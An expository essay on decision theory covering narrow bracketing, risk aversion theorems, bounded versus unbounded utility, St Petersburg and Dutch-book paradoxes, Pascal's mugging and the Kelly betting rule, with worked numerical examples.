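The online essay *Are your values about the world, or the effects of your actions* imagines an agent that values each act at the square root of the number of lives the act saves. The agent can take a 90% chance of saving one life or a 50% chance of saving three. It values the safer option at 0.9 × √1 = 0.90 and the riskier one at 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87, so it takes the safer option every time. Over a hundred independent choices, it saves 90 lives on average. Always taking the riskier option would save 150 on average, and would save fewer lives than the safer option in only about one in 30,000 such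 series.

The safer policy is also worse if we apply the agent's own square-root utility function to the total number of lives saved. After ten choices, the expected square root of that total is 3.00 under the safer policy and 3.82 under the riskier one.

Applying the square root to the total number of lives removes the fault. If the agent has already saved one person, the safer option now has an expected utility of 1.37 and the riskier one 1.50. The agent takes the safer option only if it has saved nobody and has no more choices to come. Adding up the scores of separate acts doesn't work, as the essay points out in a footnote. An agent that did this could gain 2 without having saved anyone, by saving four people one at a time (a score of 4) and then undoing all four rescues in a single act (a score of −√4 = −2).

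An agent that applies the square root to the total is still cautious about risks that don't average out. If the hundred attempts all succeed or fail together, the choice is between a 90% chance of saving 100 lives and a 50% chance of saving 300. The agent prefers the 90% chance, which has an expected utility of 9.0, compared with 8.7 for the 50% chance.

### A dominated pair for almost every curve

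The safer policy for saving lives would still occasionally have turned out better, but with money, choosing separately can produce a result that is worse by any standard. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) prove that a "narrow bracketer", an agent that decides on each gamble without regard to the others it holds, will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions unless its absolute risk aversion is constant. A combination is dominated if another available one gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given sum of money, and a higher chance of reaching some sums.

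The proof compares a gamble with a copy in which every prize is larger by the same amount. Suppose a narrow bracketer applies square-root utility to the prizes in each of these decisions:

1. a sure 30 units, or an even chance of 0 or 100
2. a sure 140 units, or an even chance of 100 or 200

The agent values the gamble in decision 1 at 25, so it takes the sure 30. It values the gamble in decision 2 at 145.7, so it takes the gamble. Together, these choices give it an even chance of 130 or 230. The opposite choices would have given it an even chance of 140 or 240.

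The agent gave up 20 units of average payoff to avoid the risk in decision 1, but refused to give up 10 to avoid an equally large risk in decision 2. Its risk premiums for the two gambles are 25 and 4.3, and someone who chose the sure sums carefully could make the agent forgo almost all of the difference, 20.7. The same construction works whenever adding a fixed sum to all the prizes changes the risk premium. The construction doesn't assume expected utility, so it also applies to many agents that weight probabilities.

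Rabin and Weizsäcker also study agents that maximise a weighted average of the expected utility of the total and the sum of the expected utilities of the separate gambles. If the utility function is smooth and doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion, any weight on the separate gambles, however small, will make the agent choose a dominated pair in some situation.

### Why exponential utility is an exception

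Suppose an agent has the utility function −e^(−αx) and holds some other gamble that pays y. The utility of the two payoffs together is

−e^(−α(x + y)) = −e^(−αx) × e^(−αy)

If the gambles are independent, the expectation of this product is the product of the two expectations. The gamble already held therefore multiplies the expected utility of every new option by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. Under linear utility, it adds the same number to each option's expected utility, which also preserves the ranking. Agents of either kind can judge independent gambles one at a time and make the same decisions as if they had considered them together.

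Among smooth utility functions, only linear and exponential ones make an agent judge a gamble the same way whatever else it holds. Such an agent's risk premium must not change when it receives a sure sum. For a small gamble, the premium is proportional to absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, so this ratio must be the same at every level of wealth. The slope of the utility curve therefore changes at a constant percentage rate, which makes the function exponential, or linear if the rate is zero. Johann Pfanzagl usually gets the credit for this result.

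The exception covers only independent gambles. The agent with α = 0.01 values an even chance of 0 or 100 at 38. Suppose it owns one ticket that pays 100 if a coin lands heads and another that pays 100 if the same coin lands tails. If it considers them separately, it will sell each for 40 and end up with 80, although together they guaranteed 100. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that when gambles may be correlated, a narrow bracketer is safe from such losses only if it is risk-neutral.

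### How often people choose dominated pairs

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman had published in 1981. Each participant made two decisions printed on the same sheet:

- a sure gain of £2.40, or a 25% chance of gaining £10
- a sure loss of £7.50, or a 75% chance of losing £10

Participants were told in the instructions that both results would count. Someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss has a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, so they are 10 pence better whether the person gains or loses.

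The 190 participants, mostly students, each saw one version of the problem.

| Version | Participants | Chose the dominated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Real money | 53 | 28% |
| Hypothetical money | 44 | 34% |
| Hypothetical money, amounts 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| Real money, with the four combined results shown | 45 | 0% |

In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 60% chose the dominated pair for small real stakes, compared with 28% in Rabin and Weizsäcker's study. Those 28% can't all have been careless about money, since nobody chose that pair once the sheet showed the totals. Narrow bracketing is also more common than 28%, because many people who bracket narrowly would choose some other pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89% of the decisions in their study by bracketing narrowly, though they had to assume that everybody shared one utility function.

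In a survey of the American public that used a version of the problem with hypothetical amounts in the hundreds of dollars, 66% chose the dominated combination, but 6% did when they saw the totals. For another pair of decisions, 29% still chose the dominated combination when they saw the totals. Narrow bracketing can't explain that result, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for it.

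### Samuelson's bet

Many people who would refuse a single bet find a series of such bets attractive. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson recalls offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss, in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets together have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money.

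Samuelson proved that an expected-utility agent can't have both preferences if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it could reach during the series. Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* gives a version of the proof that starts from the last bet. The first 99 bets leave the colleague somewhere between $9,900 poorer and $19,800 richer. By assumption, he would refuse one more bet at any of those levels, so he must prefer a package of 99 bets to a package of 100. By the same reasoning, he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to no bets at all.

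The condition about wealth is strong. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses the single bet only if it owns less than $200. An agent with exponential utility and α = 0.005 refuses it at every level of wealth, but its preferences are hard to sympathise with, because it values one bet at −$1.65 and so would pay up to $165 to avoid a package of a hundred such bets.

If the condition fails, an expected-utility agent can agree with the colleague. Suppose an agent's utility is linear except for a kink at its starting wealth, below which each dollar counts 3.5 times as much. The expected utility of one bet is ½ × 200 − ½ × 350 = −75, that of two bets is −25, and that of three is about +56. The agent therefore refuses one or two bets, as the colleague said he would, but accepts three. Samuelson recognised that such a kink could justify refusing the single bet, but thought this a quibble, since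 a gift of one dollar would move the agent off the kink.

Agents that weight probabilities can accept the series even if they would refuse the single bet at any wealth. The agent with linear utility and weight p² values one bet at −$25, two at −$12.50, three at about +$9 and a hundred at about +$4,150. Stefánsson traces the disagreement to a principle in the proof: if an agent would refuse an extra bet after every possible result of the earlier ones, it must also prefer the package without that bet. He argues that people who think risk aversion can be rational have good reason to reject this principle. The p² agent violates the principle because it prefers a package of 100 bets to a package of 99 but would always refuse the hundredth after seeing how the first 99 turned out. This kind of reversal makes the agent vulnerable to a money pump.

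Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, and it becomes safer for each of its owners only if more owners share the risk. Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets that would each win $2 or lose $1. The exponential agent that would pay $165 to escape the large bets values these hundred small ones at about $49 in total, almost their average payoff of $50.

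### From small bets to absurd ones

Samuelson's theorem concerns repeating a bet. In 2000, Matthew Rabin published a theorem about what refusing a small bet implies for a single large one. Suppose an agent has concave utility for its total wealth, and at every level of wealth it refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. Let r be the utility it would lose if it lost 100 now.

- **Gains.** Since the agent refuses the bet, gaining 110 adds at most r. If it were already 110 richer, it would refuse the bet again, so the next 110 adds at most as much as the 100 units just below. Because the curve is concave, those 100 units account for at most 10/11 of what the first 110 added. Each further 110 therefore adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and no gain, however large, can add more than r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.
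- **Losses.** Losing the first 100 costs r, and losing the second costs at least r, because the curve gets steeper further down. An agent that is 200 poorer also refuses the bet, so losing a third 100 costs at least as much as gaining 110 from there would add. Those 110 units lie lower on the curve than the first 100, so they are worth at least 1.1r. The third and fourth losses of 100 therefore cost at least 1.1r each, the next two at least 1.21r each, and so on. Ten of them cost at least 12.2r.

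Losing 1,000 therefore reduces utility by more than any gain could increase it, so the agent refuses an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simpler derivation in which the threshold loss is 1,680. They show that the slope of the curve must fall to at most 10/11 of its previous value every 210 units. If the agent were 21,000 units richer, an extra unit would be worth less than 1/13,000 of what it is worth now.

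This argument also requires the agent to refuse the bet at every level of wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 only if it has less than $1,100. But a limited version of the condition has consequences almost as strange. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) cites the case of a risk-averse agent that refuses the bet whenever it has less than $300,000. If it has less than $290,000, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

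Hardly anyone would refuse that, but many people with comfortable savings would refuse the small bet, so the curvature of their utility for wealth can't be why they refuse. Readers of *Weird Things About Money* pointed out that some of them may not want the trouble of arranging the bet, or may doubt that the other side would pay.

### Wealth or income

Cox and Sadiraj reply that Rabin's argument refutes only the kind of expected utility theory in which prizes are levels of total wealth. The axioms also allow prizes to be gains and losses. In that case, an agent's refusal of the small bet doesn't depend on its wealth, so Rabin's chain of comparisons at ever higher and lower levels of wealth can't begin.

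For example, they define the utility of a gain y as y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and as 0.9y + 0.1 for smaller gains and for losses. Whatever its wealth, an agent with this function won't risk losing 100 at even odds unless it could gain at least about 149. But it would risk 1,680 at the same odds to gain 3,412, which is reasonable. They also propose a function that takes initial wealth and income as separate inputs, so that wealth can affect the agent's caution without being added to its winnings.

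They are right about the axioms. But an agent that applies this function to each gamble separately is bracketing narrowly, and the function is neither linear nor exponential over its whole range. The agent would pay 10 to avoid an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, and it would choose an even chance of 0 or 210 over a sure 96. Together, these choices give it an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 200. The opposite choices would have given it an even chance of losing 4 or gaining 206, which is better by 6 in either case.

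The agent could avoid this by adding the two gambles together before applying the function. It would then need a rule for which gambles count as one income, such as all those from one day or one year. If it combined all its gains and losses over a lifetime, income would play much the same role as wealth, and Rabin's argument would apply again.

### Other risks already held

Most people already face risks from investments, jobs and health. Mu and colleagues show that these "background" risks can make a small favourable gamble worth taking for anyone who prefers more money to less.

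Suppose a person's wealth is uncertain, and she can add an independent, even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. For any target level of wealth, the gamble lifts her to the target if she wins and would otherwise have fallen short by up to $11. It drops her below the target if she loses and would otherwise have cleared it by less than $10. If her wealth without the gamble is about equally likely to fall anywhere near the target, the first case is more likely than the second, because $11 is more than $10, so the gamble raises her chance of reaching the target. If this is true of every target, taking the gamble dominates refusing it.

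The argument could fail if the probability density of her wealth rose steeply just below some target, because few cases would then lie below the target and many just above it. Mu and colleagues therefore compare the riskiness of the gamble with the size of the background risk. The size of the background risk is one divided by the fastest percentage rate at which the density rises. The riskiness of the gamble is one divided by the absolute risk aversion at which an agent with exponential utility would be indifferent to it. For this gamble, the riskiness is about 110. Accepting the gamble is dominant if its riskiness is no greater than the size of the background risk.

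Mu and colleagues translate the condition into standard deviations for two bell-like distributions with thicker tails than the normal. The person must accept the $10 gamble if the standard deviation of her wealth is at least $156 (Laplace distribution) or $200 (logistic). For an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550, the thresholds are $7,785 and $9,984. Someone with $100,000 in an American share index fund faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 a day and $15,000 a year. Yet in a survey they cite, 71% of wealthy clients of an American bank refused the $500 gamble when offered it hypothetically.

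If a person takes her other risks into account and prefers more money, neither probability weighting nor loss aversion can explain refusals like these. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse must be considering the gamble in isolation. The theorem is no objection to caution about gambles that are large compared with a person's other risks.

It also requires very bad results to remain possible. If the person's wealth could never fall below $50,000, the gamble would lower her worst result to $49,990, and she could refuse it if she cared only about the worst case. Mu and colleagues avoid this by assuming either that the background risk has no lower limit or that some protection, such as bankruptcy, limits how far her final wealth can fall. Exponential agents ignore independent background risk, but they aren't counterexamples when that risk has no lower limit. If the risk is large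 enough for the theorem to apply, an exponential agent that would refuse the gamble has an expected utility of minus infinity whether it accepts or refuses, so expected utility can't rank the two choices.

### Aggregation and arbitrage

Stuart Armstrong, in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, argues that facing many gambles pushes an agent towards maximising the average. The average total of many independent gambles grows in proportion to their number, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A hundred of Samuelson's bets have an average total of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500, while ten thousand have an average total of $500,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000.

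Armstrong assumes that the agent never prefers a gamble to receiving its average payoff with certainty, and that it values a gamble at close to that average if the spread is relatively small. If the agent faces enough favourable gambles of limited spread, it must accept nearly all of them, because refusing many would lower its average total payoff by more than avoiding their risk could be worth. He states this for payoffs measured in utility. For money, the assumption about spread is open to doubt, since the exponential agent with α = 0.005 values the ten thousand bets at about −$16,500.

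Armstrong also argued from arbitrage that agents should value tradable gambles at their expected cash payout. The heads and tails tickets together pay a guaranteed 100, and neither has an advantage over the other, so each should trade at 50. An agent that values a ticket at 40 and sells it at that price loses 10 units to the dealer who buys it.

The agent can avoid this loss by checking the market price, like the insurance customer who looks for a cheaper insurer. At a price of 50, an agent with logarithmic utility would still sell its ticket to get rid of the risk, while an agent with linear utility wouldn't care whether it sold.

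The argument also relies on tickets whose risks cancel out. If everyone were like the logarithmic agent that will be poorer if it rains, a small rain ticket would trade at that agent's price of about 0.67, although its expected payoff is 0.50. Nobody could make a riskless profit from the difference, because anyone who sold such tickets would have to pay out in the rain, when money was scarcest.

Aggregation and arbitrage don't constrain an agent facing a gamble that it can't repeat, divide or trade. Armstrong (2009), in *In conclusion*, accepts this limit and gives a St Petersburg game with prizes in utility as an example. For rare gambles that extreme, he prefers a rule that penalises enormous spreads, and regards expected utility as only one of the available choices.

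## Very large stakes and bounded utility

An agent that faces many ordinary gambles has reasons to maximise its average payoff. But an agent with linear utility values some gambles whose prizes have no upper limit above any sure sum, which is a reason not to maximise the average in those cases.

### The St Petersburg game

A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $1 if the first toss is heads, and each tails before the first heads doubles the prize. An agent with linear utility values the game at

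½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum is infinite, so the agent would give everything it owns for one play, even though it has a 75% chance of winning $2 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calls this an apparent counterexample to the principle of maximising expected value.

Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives this particular game a finite value. The expected logarithm of the prize is ln 2, so an agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth values the game at $2. If it already owns $1,000, it values the game at about $6.

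Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's version, a game that ends on toss n pays 10^(2ⁿ) dollars, so the first three prizes are $100, $10,000 and $100 million. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize, their utilities are 2, 4 and 8, and the expected utility of the game is 1 + 1 + 1 + …. The same method works against any utility function without an upper limit, since some prize for toss n will always have a utility of at least 2ⁿ.

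Menger's argument fails if utility has an upper limit. The exponential function −e^(−0.01x) never rises above zero, and an agent with this function and no other wealth values the original St. Petersburg game at about $3.96 and Menger's at about $169. But the function has no lower limit, so a game with fast-growing losses can still have an expected utility of minus infinity. Only a function bounded both above and below gives every such game a finite expected utility.

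In *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*, Lynn objects that a limit on utility seems made up, whereas the supply of dollars really is finite. If the 32nd toss always counts as heads, the top prize is about $2 billion, roughly the largest American lottery jackpot, and the average payout is only $16.50. This is a good answer when the game is played for money, but it is less helpful for lives or years of life, where an agent may not know how large the limit is. The agent's expected utility could still be infinite unless the probabilities it assigns to ever larger amounts fall quickly enough.

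### Savage's axioms

The usual version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes and allows unbounded utility. In Savage's theory, the agent ranks "acts", which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world and can have infinitely many outcomes. Part of his seventh axiom (P7) is that one act is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other could yield. In 1970, Peter Fishburn published a proof that Savage's axioms together imply a bounded utility function.

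The contradiction comes from comparing two St Petersburg games. Suppose utility has no upper limit. Let G be a game with ever better prizes, whose utilities are at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and let G+ be the same game with a better first prize.

1. G is better than any single outcome. If we replace every prize after some toss with the first prize, we get an ordinary gamble no better than G, and by waiting long enough we can make its expected utility as high as we like.
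2. G is therefore better than each possible outcome of G+, so by P7 it is at least as good as G+.
3. G+ gives a better prize if the first toss is heads and the same prizes otherwise, so G+ must be better than G.

A defender of unbounded utility can deny that a rational agent must rank such games or apply P7 to them. Savage's other six axioms still give an expected-utility function for acts with finitely many outcomes, and don't require it to be bounded. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms for a set of lotteries that all have finite expected utility, though utility can be unbounded and the lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, revises Savage's axioms so that they exclude the most troublesome infinite games without mentioning utility.

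These repairs leave the agent with no ranking of the games they exclude. This matters little if nobody can offer such a game, but it matters more if ordinary choices have infinitely many possible results.

### McGee's Dutch book

In "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee argued against unbounded utility using bets that each have finite stakes. A finite series of trades can't exploit an expected-utility agent that considers its choices together, so he used infinitely many.

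In *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, Lopez-Wild describes a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table gives the agent's gains and losses in units of its utility.

| | First tails on toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | 0 |
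| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 0 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected gain of 1. For bet 2, this is ¼ × 12 − ½ × 4. But an agent that takes every bet loses 1 however the coin lands.

If the agent stops after ten bets, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being 11,263 ahead and is otherwise 1 behind, for an average gain of 10. Each further bet halves the chance of winning and more than doubles the amount won. After infinitely many bets, no winning outcome remains, so the expected gain disappears.

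The online essay *Trust in Bayes* notes that the argument doesn't require linear utility or any infinitely good outcome, only outcomes that keep getting better without limit. The argument fails if utility is bounded. The expected utility of the whole series of bets is then the limit of the expected utilities after one bet, two bets and so on, so bets that each raise expected utility can't add up to a certain loss.

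Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend unbounded utility by denying that an agent who approves of each bet in an infinite package must approve of the whole package. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who will lose her place in the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she takes, she does better to take any given piece as well, but if she takes them all, she loses her place. Infinite packages can therefore cause trouble even when no chance is involved and utility is bounded.

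An agent choosing from all of McGee's bets at once can therefore take a finite number and refuse the rest, though no number is best because taking more is always better. If the bets arrive one at a time, an agent that can't bind itself to stop, and believes that its present choice won't affect later ones, will take every bet and lose. Arntzenius and colleagues regard this agent as rational but unlucky. This verdict is harder to accept than their answer to the first case, though the agent loses for certain only if someone can complete infinitely many bets and cover stakes of any size. Lopez-Wild considers such stakes unrealistic, and would admit an infinite package of bets only if its expected payoff is the limit of the expected payoffs of its finite parts.

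### Linear up to a point

A bounded utility function can't be linear in lives without limit. If every life adds the same amount c, utility passes any bound B after B/c lives. But a bounded function can be nearly linear over a large range. If the utility of x lives is 1 − e^(−x/K), where K is a trillion, the millionth life adds only about one part in a million less than the first. So even if rationality requires bounded utility, that requirement implies almost nothing about how curved a utility function should be at ordinary stakes.

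### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Bounded utility has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

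Someone who accepts every trade is reckless. They would give up any sure payoff, however good, for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough payoff. Someone is timid if they refuse a trade at some point because no payoff could make up for a slight drop in probability. For anyone who isn't timid, some payoff always makes the next slight drop worthwhile, so by transitivity they must prefer the last ticket to the first, which is reckless. The only way to avoid both is to have intransitive preferences. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, and intransitive preferences that form a cycle expose an agent to money pumps.

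Under expected utility theory, an agent is timid if its utility is bounded above and reckless if it isn't. Weighting probabilities doesn't prevent the recklessness, because in Buchak's theory a chance p of a payoff y is worth r(p) × u(y), which still grows without limit if u does and r(p) is above zero.

Suppose we start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and change the prospect in steps. Each step multiplies the number of lives saved by ten in the same 99% of winning cases and reduces it by one in the other 1%. Every step looks like a clear improvement, but after a thousand of them we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise save nobody. A timid agent must refuse at least one of these steps. For example, an agent whose utility for saving x lives is 1 − e^(−x/100,000) refuses to go from a 9.9% chance of saving 10 million people to a 9.9% chance of saving 100 million,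 because the step also brings a 0.1% chance of saving one person fewer.

Timid agents can also be strangely sensitive to lives they can't affect. Suppose 3 million people live in another galaxy if a coin landed heads, and nobody lives there if it landed tails. The same agent can start one of two projects. The large one creates 3 quintillion good lives here if the coin landed heads. The small one has a one-in-two-trillion chance of creating 3 million lives, and can succeed only if the coin landed tails. The agent chooses the small project because, if the coin landed heads, the distant lives already bring its utility close to the upper limit. If the other galaxy were certainly empty, it would choose the large one. Exponential agents ignore independent background risks, but here the distant lives and the large project depend on the same coin.

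Recklessness leads to violations of dominance. A St Petersburg game with prizes in utility is better than each of its outcomes. An agent that has played one such game would trade its winnings, whatever they were, for a second, unplayed game, even though it had no reason beforehand to prefer the second game to the first. Given weak further assumptions, a reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome to any finite good that is certain. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible but keep spending nearly everything on research into it, when they could have built a utopia.

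They find all three positions unpalatable and don't choose between them. They also show that an agent that is unsure whether to be reckless may end up reckless. If it combines its moral theories by expected utility and never goes against a ranking they all share, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, so one unbounded term makes the sum unbounded. This result can also count as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way.

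### Linear utility for lives

One good reason to accept linear utility for lives comes from the people at risk. Suppose N people are about to die, and only the number saved matters. We can save k of them, picked at random, or take a gamble with probability k/N of saving everyone. Each person's chance of survival is k/N either way, so if we go by their interests, the two options are equally good. With u(0) = 0, this means

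u(k) = (k/N) × u(N)

which is a straight line. In Harwood's case of the thousand people about to die, a decision-maker with square-root utility would save one of them for certain and refuse the gamble that all of them would vote for. John Harsanyi proved a general version in 1955: if individuals and society all follow expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Since N can be any number, nothing in the argument sets an upper limit.

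The argument covers people who will exist whatever we choose. Mennen, a writer on LessWrong, attacks a broader claim, the "linear utility hypothesis", on which n inhabited planets are worth n times as much as one. Under linear utility, a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² people living long, happy lives and a 90% chance of immediate extinction is ten times as good as a certain future of 10¹⁰⁰ such people. Mennen expects almost everyone to reject the gamble. Unanimity doesn't support it, since most of the extra people will never exist and those alive now would probably vote against it.

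Mennen's other main case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for $5 and claims, without evidence, to control the fates of an enormous number of people. If a linear agent gives the claim the same probability however large the number is, a large enough number makes paying the better choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky has discussed a "leverage penalty", credited to Robin Hanson, that lowers the probability as the number rises. If n people are in the mugger's power and only one person can save them, the chance of being that person is about 1 in n. Mennen replies that people who saw overwhelming evidence for the claim would start to take it seriously, which they could not do if their initial probability had been anywhere near that small.

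In the follow-up *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Mennen withdraws the conclusion that a linear agent should pay the mugger. The agent has to consider larger and larger possible populations, some containing honest muggers and others only impostors. Each further possibility can change which option looks better, so the expected utilities of paying and refusing don't converge, much like the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. This is a version of the St Petersburg problem. A defender of linearity could avoid it by assigning rapidly falling probabilities to larger populations, but Mennen sees no reason why the expected population size should be finite.

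Defenders of linearity also argue that events in distant places shouldn't affect the value of helping someone here. Mennen thinks this restates the linearity hypothesis, and offers a counterexample. Alice and Bob are in danger, and only one can be saved. If a copy of Alice is already safely on her way to another planet, Mennen would count that in favour of saving Bob. The example is persuasive about copies, but it gives little reason to discount a stranger's life because other strangers live far away.

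Utility could be both linear and bounded if each experience had a weight and all the weights in the universe added up to 1. A mugger who claimed to control the fates of vastly more people would then also have to claim that the agent's own weight was much smaller than the agent had thought. Mennen accepts that this would solve the problem of expected utilities that don't converge, but doubts that such weights exist in physics. An agent that made up its own weights would have to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience in another, with no justification.

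## Selection by betting and markets

An agent with linear utility can have defensible preferences and still go broke. When agents repeatedly bet from their remaining wealth, wealth concentrates among those whose bet sizes make it grow. Some utility functions will therefore be more common than others among rich bettors, regardless of which are rational.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a gambler can bet at even money, as often as she likes, on an event that happens 60% of the time. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets she will win about 60% of the time, so her wealth will grow per bet by a factor close to

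(1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4

This is the geometric expectation of one bet. Its logarithm, 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f), is highest where the slope is zero:

0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f)

In 1956 John Kelly published a rule that tells a gambler to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth at each bet. For an even-money bet with a chance p of winning that is above one half, she should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of her wealth. If p is 0.6, that fraction is 20%, and a gambler who always stakes this much will typically see her wealth grow by about 2% a bet.

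The table compares four stakes. Wealth starts at 1, and "typical" means that the gambler wins exactly 60% of her bets.

| Stake | Average growth per bet | Typical growth per bet | Average wealth after 100 bets | Typical wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 20% | −100% | 83 million | 0 |

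Betting half the Kelly stake reduces the typical growth of a gambler's wealth by only a quarter, but betting twice the Kelly stake makes her slowly poorer, even though every bet is in her favour.

An agent with linear utility stakes everything on each bet, because each unit staked returns 1.2 units on average. After ten bets its expected wealth is 6.2 times what it started with, but it has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten and ending with 1,024 times its starting wealth. Otherwise it ends with nothing. The Kelly bettor's expected wealth is only 1.48 times what she started with, and with six wins and four losses she ends with 1.22 times.

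Every agent with strictly convex utility accepts fair all-or-nothing bets. For example, if an agent's utility is the square of its wealth and it stakes a fraction f on a fair coin at even money, its expected utility is ½(1 + f)² + ½(1 − f)² = 1 + f² times its utility before the bet. This is highest at f = 1, so the agent stakes everything. At even money, this agent would stake everything on any event with more than a 25% chance of happening. A linear agent is indifferent to fair bets and stakes everything only on favourable ones. Fair bets are easier to find, so convex agents have more ways to ruin themselves.

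In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Ole Peters (2019) describes a bet in which heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails takes away 40%. The average outcome of a toss is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a toss. In *Ergodicity Economics*, Peters has the player toss the coin once a minute. After an hour, average wealth is 18.7 times its starting level, typical wealth is 4% of its starting level, and the chance of being ahead is about 18%. A Kelly bettor who could choose her stake would bet a quarter of her wealth on each toss and typically gain 0.6% a toss.

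### Counting survivors or counting wealth

Betting selects against an agent, in the usual sense, if the agent's share of total wealth goes to zero with probability one as the bets continue. This happens to agents with linear or convex utility that stake everything on each bet. Yet when the bets are favourable, staking everything gives the highest expected wealth of any strategy after any finite number of rounds.

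If a billion linear agents bet on separate events, each with a 60% chance of winning, about 37,000 of them still have money after 20 bets, and each of those has about a million times its starting wealth. Together they have 38 times what the billion started with, while a billion Kelly bettors would have 2.2 times. After 60 bets, the chance that even one linear agent has any money is about 1 in 20,000. Expected wealth per agent is by then 56,000 times the starting amount, but it comes entirely from that small chance.

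Economists have disagreed about the same reversal in financial markets. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that "noise traders", whose beliefs are mistaken, could prosper as a group even if each of them was bound to lose out eventually, because a lucky few would do extremely well. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, replied that this calculation lets the number of traders go to infinity before time does. With any fixed number of traders, the group's share of wealth goes to zero over time. They considered this the right calculation because real economies have finitely many traders.

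They are right about where such a group ends up. Larger groups take longer to get there, but in the example above, a thousand times as many linear agents would last only 13 or 14 more bets. Over a short series of separate bets in a large population, though, expected wealth better predicts what the group will own.

Blume and Easley describe a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner that firms maximising the expected discounted sum of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms following some other policies have a chance of lasting for ever. After enough time, nearly all the surviving firms could be ones that never maximised profits.

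### Whether Kelly betting requires logarithmic utility

The LessWrong writer SimonM argued that the Kelly rule is about repeated bets, and that people pay too much attention to its link with logarithmic utility. He said he had no real sense of his own utility function but knew that he wanted to be able to repeat his actions without risking ruin.

Abram Demski replied that repetition by itself gives a linear agent no reason to bet differently. If bets are independent, the average of the product of their returns is the product of their averages, so an agent that wants the highest expected wealth after a hundred bets should maximise expected wealth at each one. If someone finds this way of betting insane, her utility for money isn't linear.

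The usual derivation also assumes a typical run of luck. Demski's example is a fair coin that returns three times the stake on heads. A gambler with $100 stakes half her wealth on each of 100 tosses, so heads doubles it and tails halves it. With 50 heads she ends with $100, with 51 she ends with $400, and with 49 she ends with $25. Each of the last two results is almost as likely as an even split, and their average is $212.50. A plan made only for the even split therefore leaves out much of what an expected-wealth maximiser cares about.

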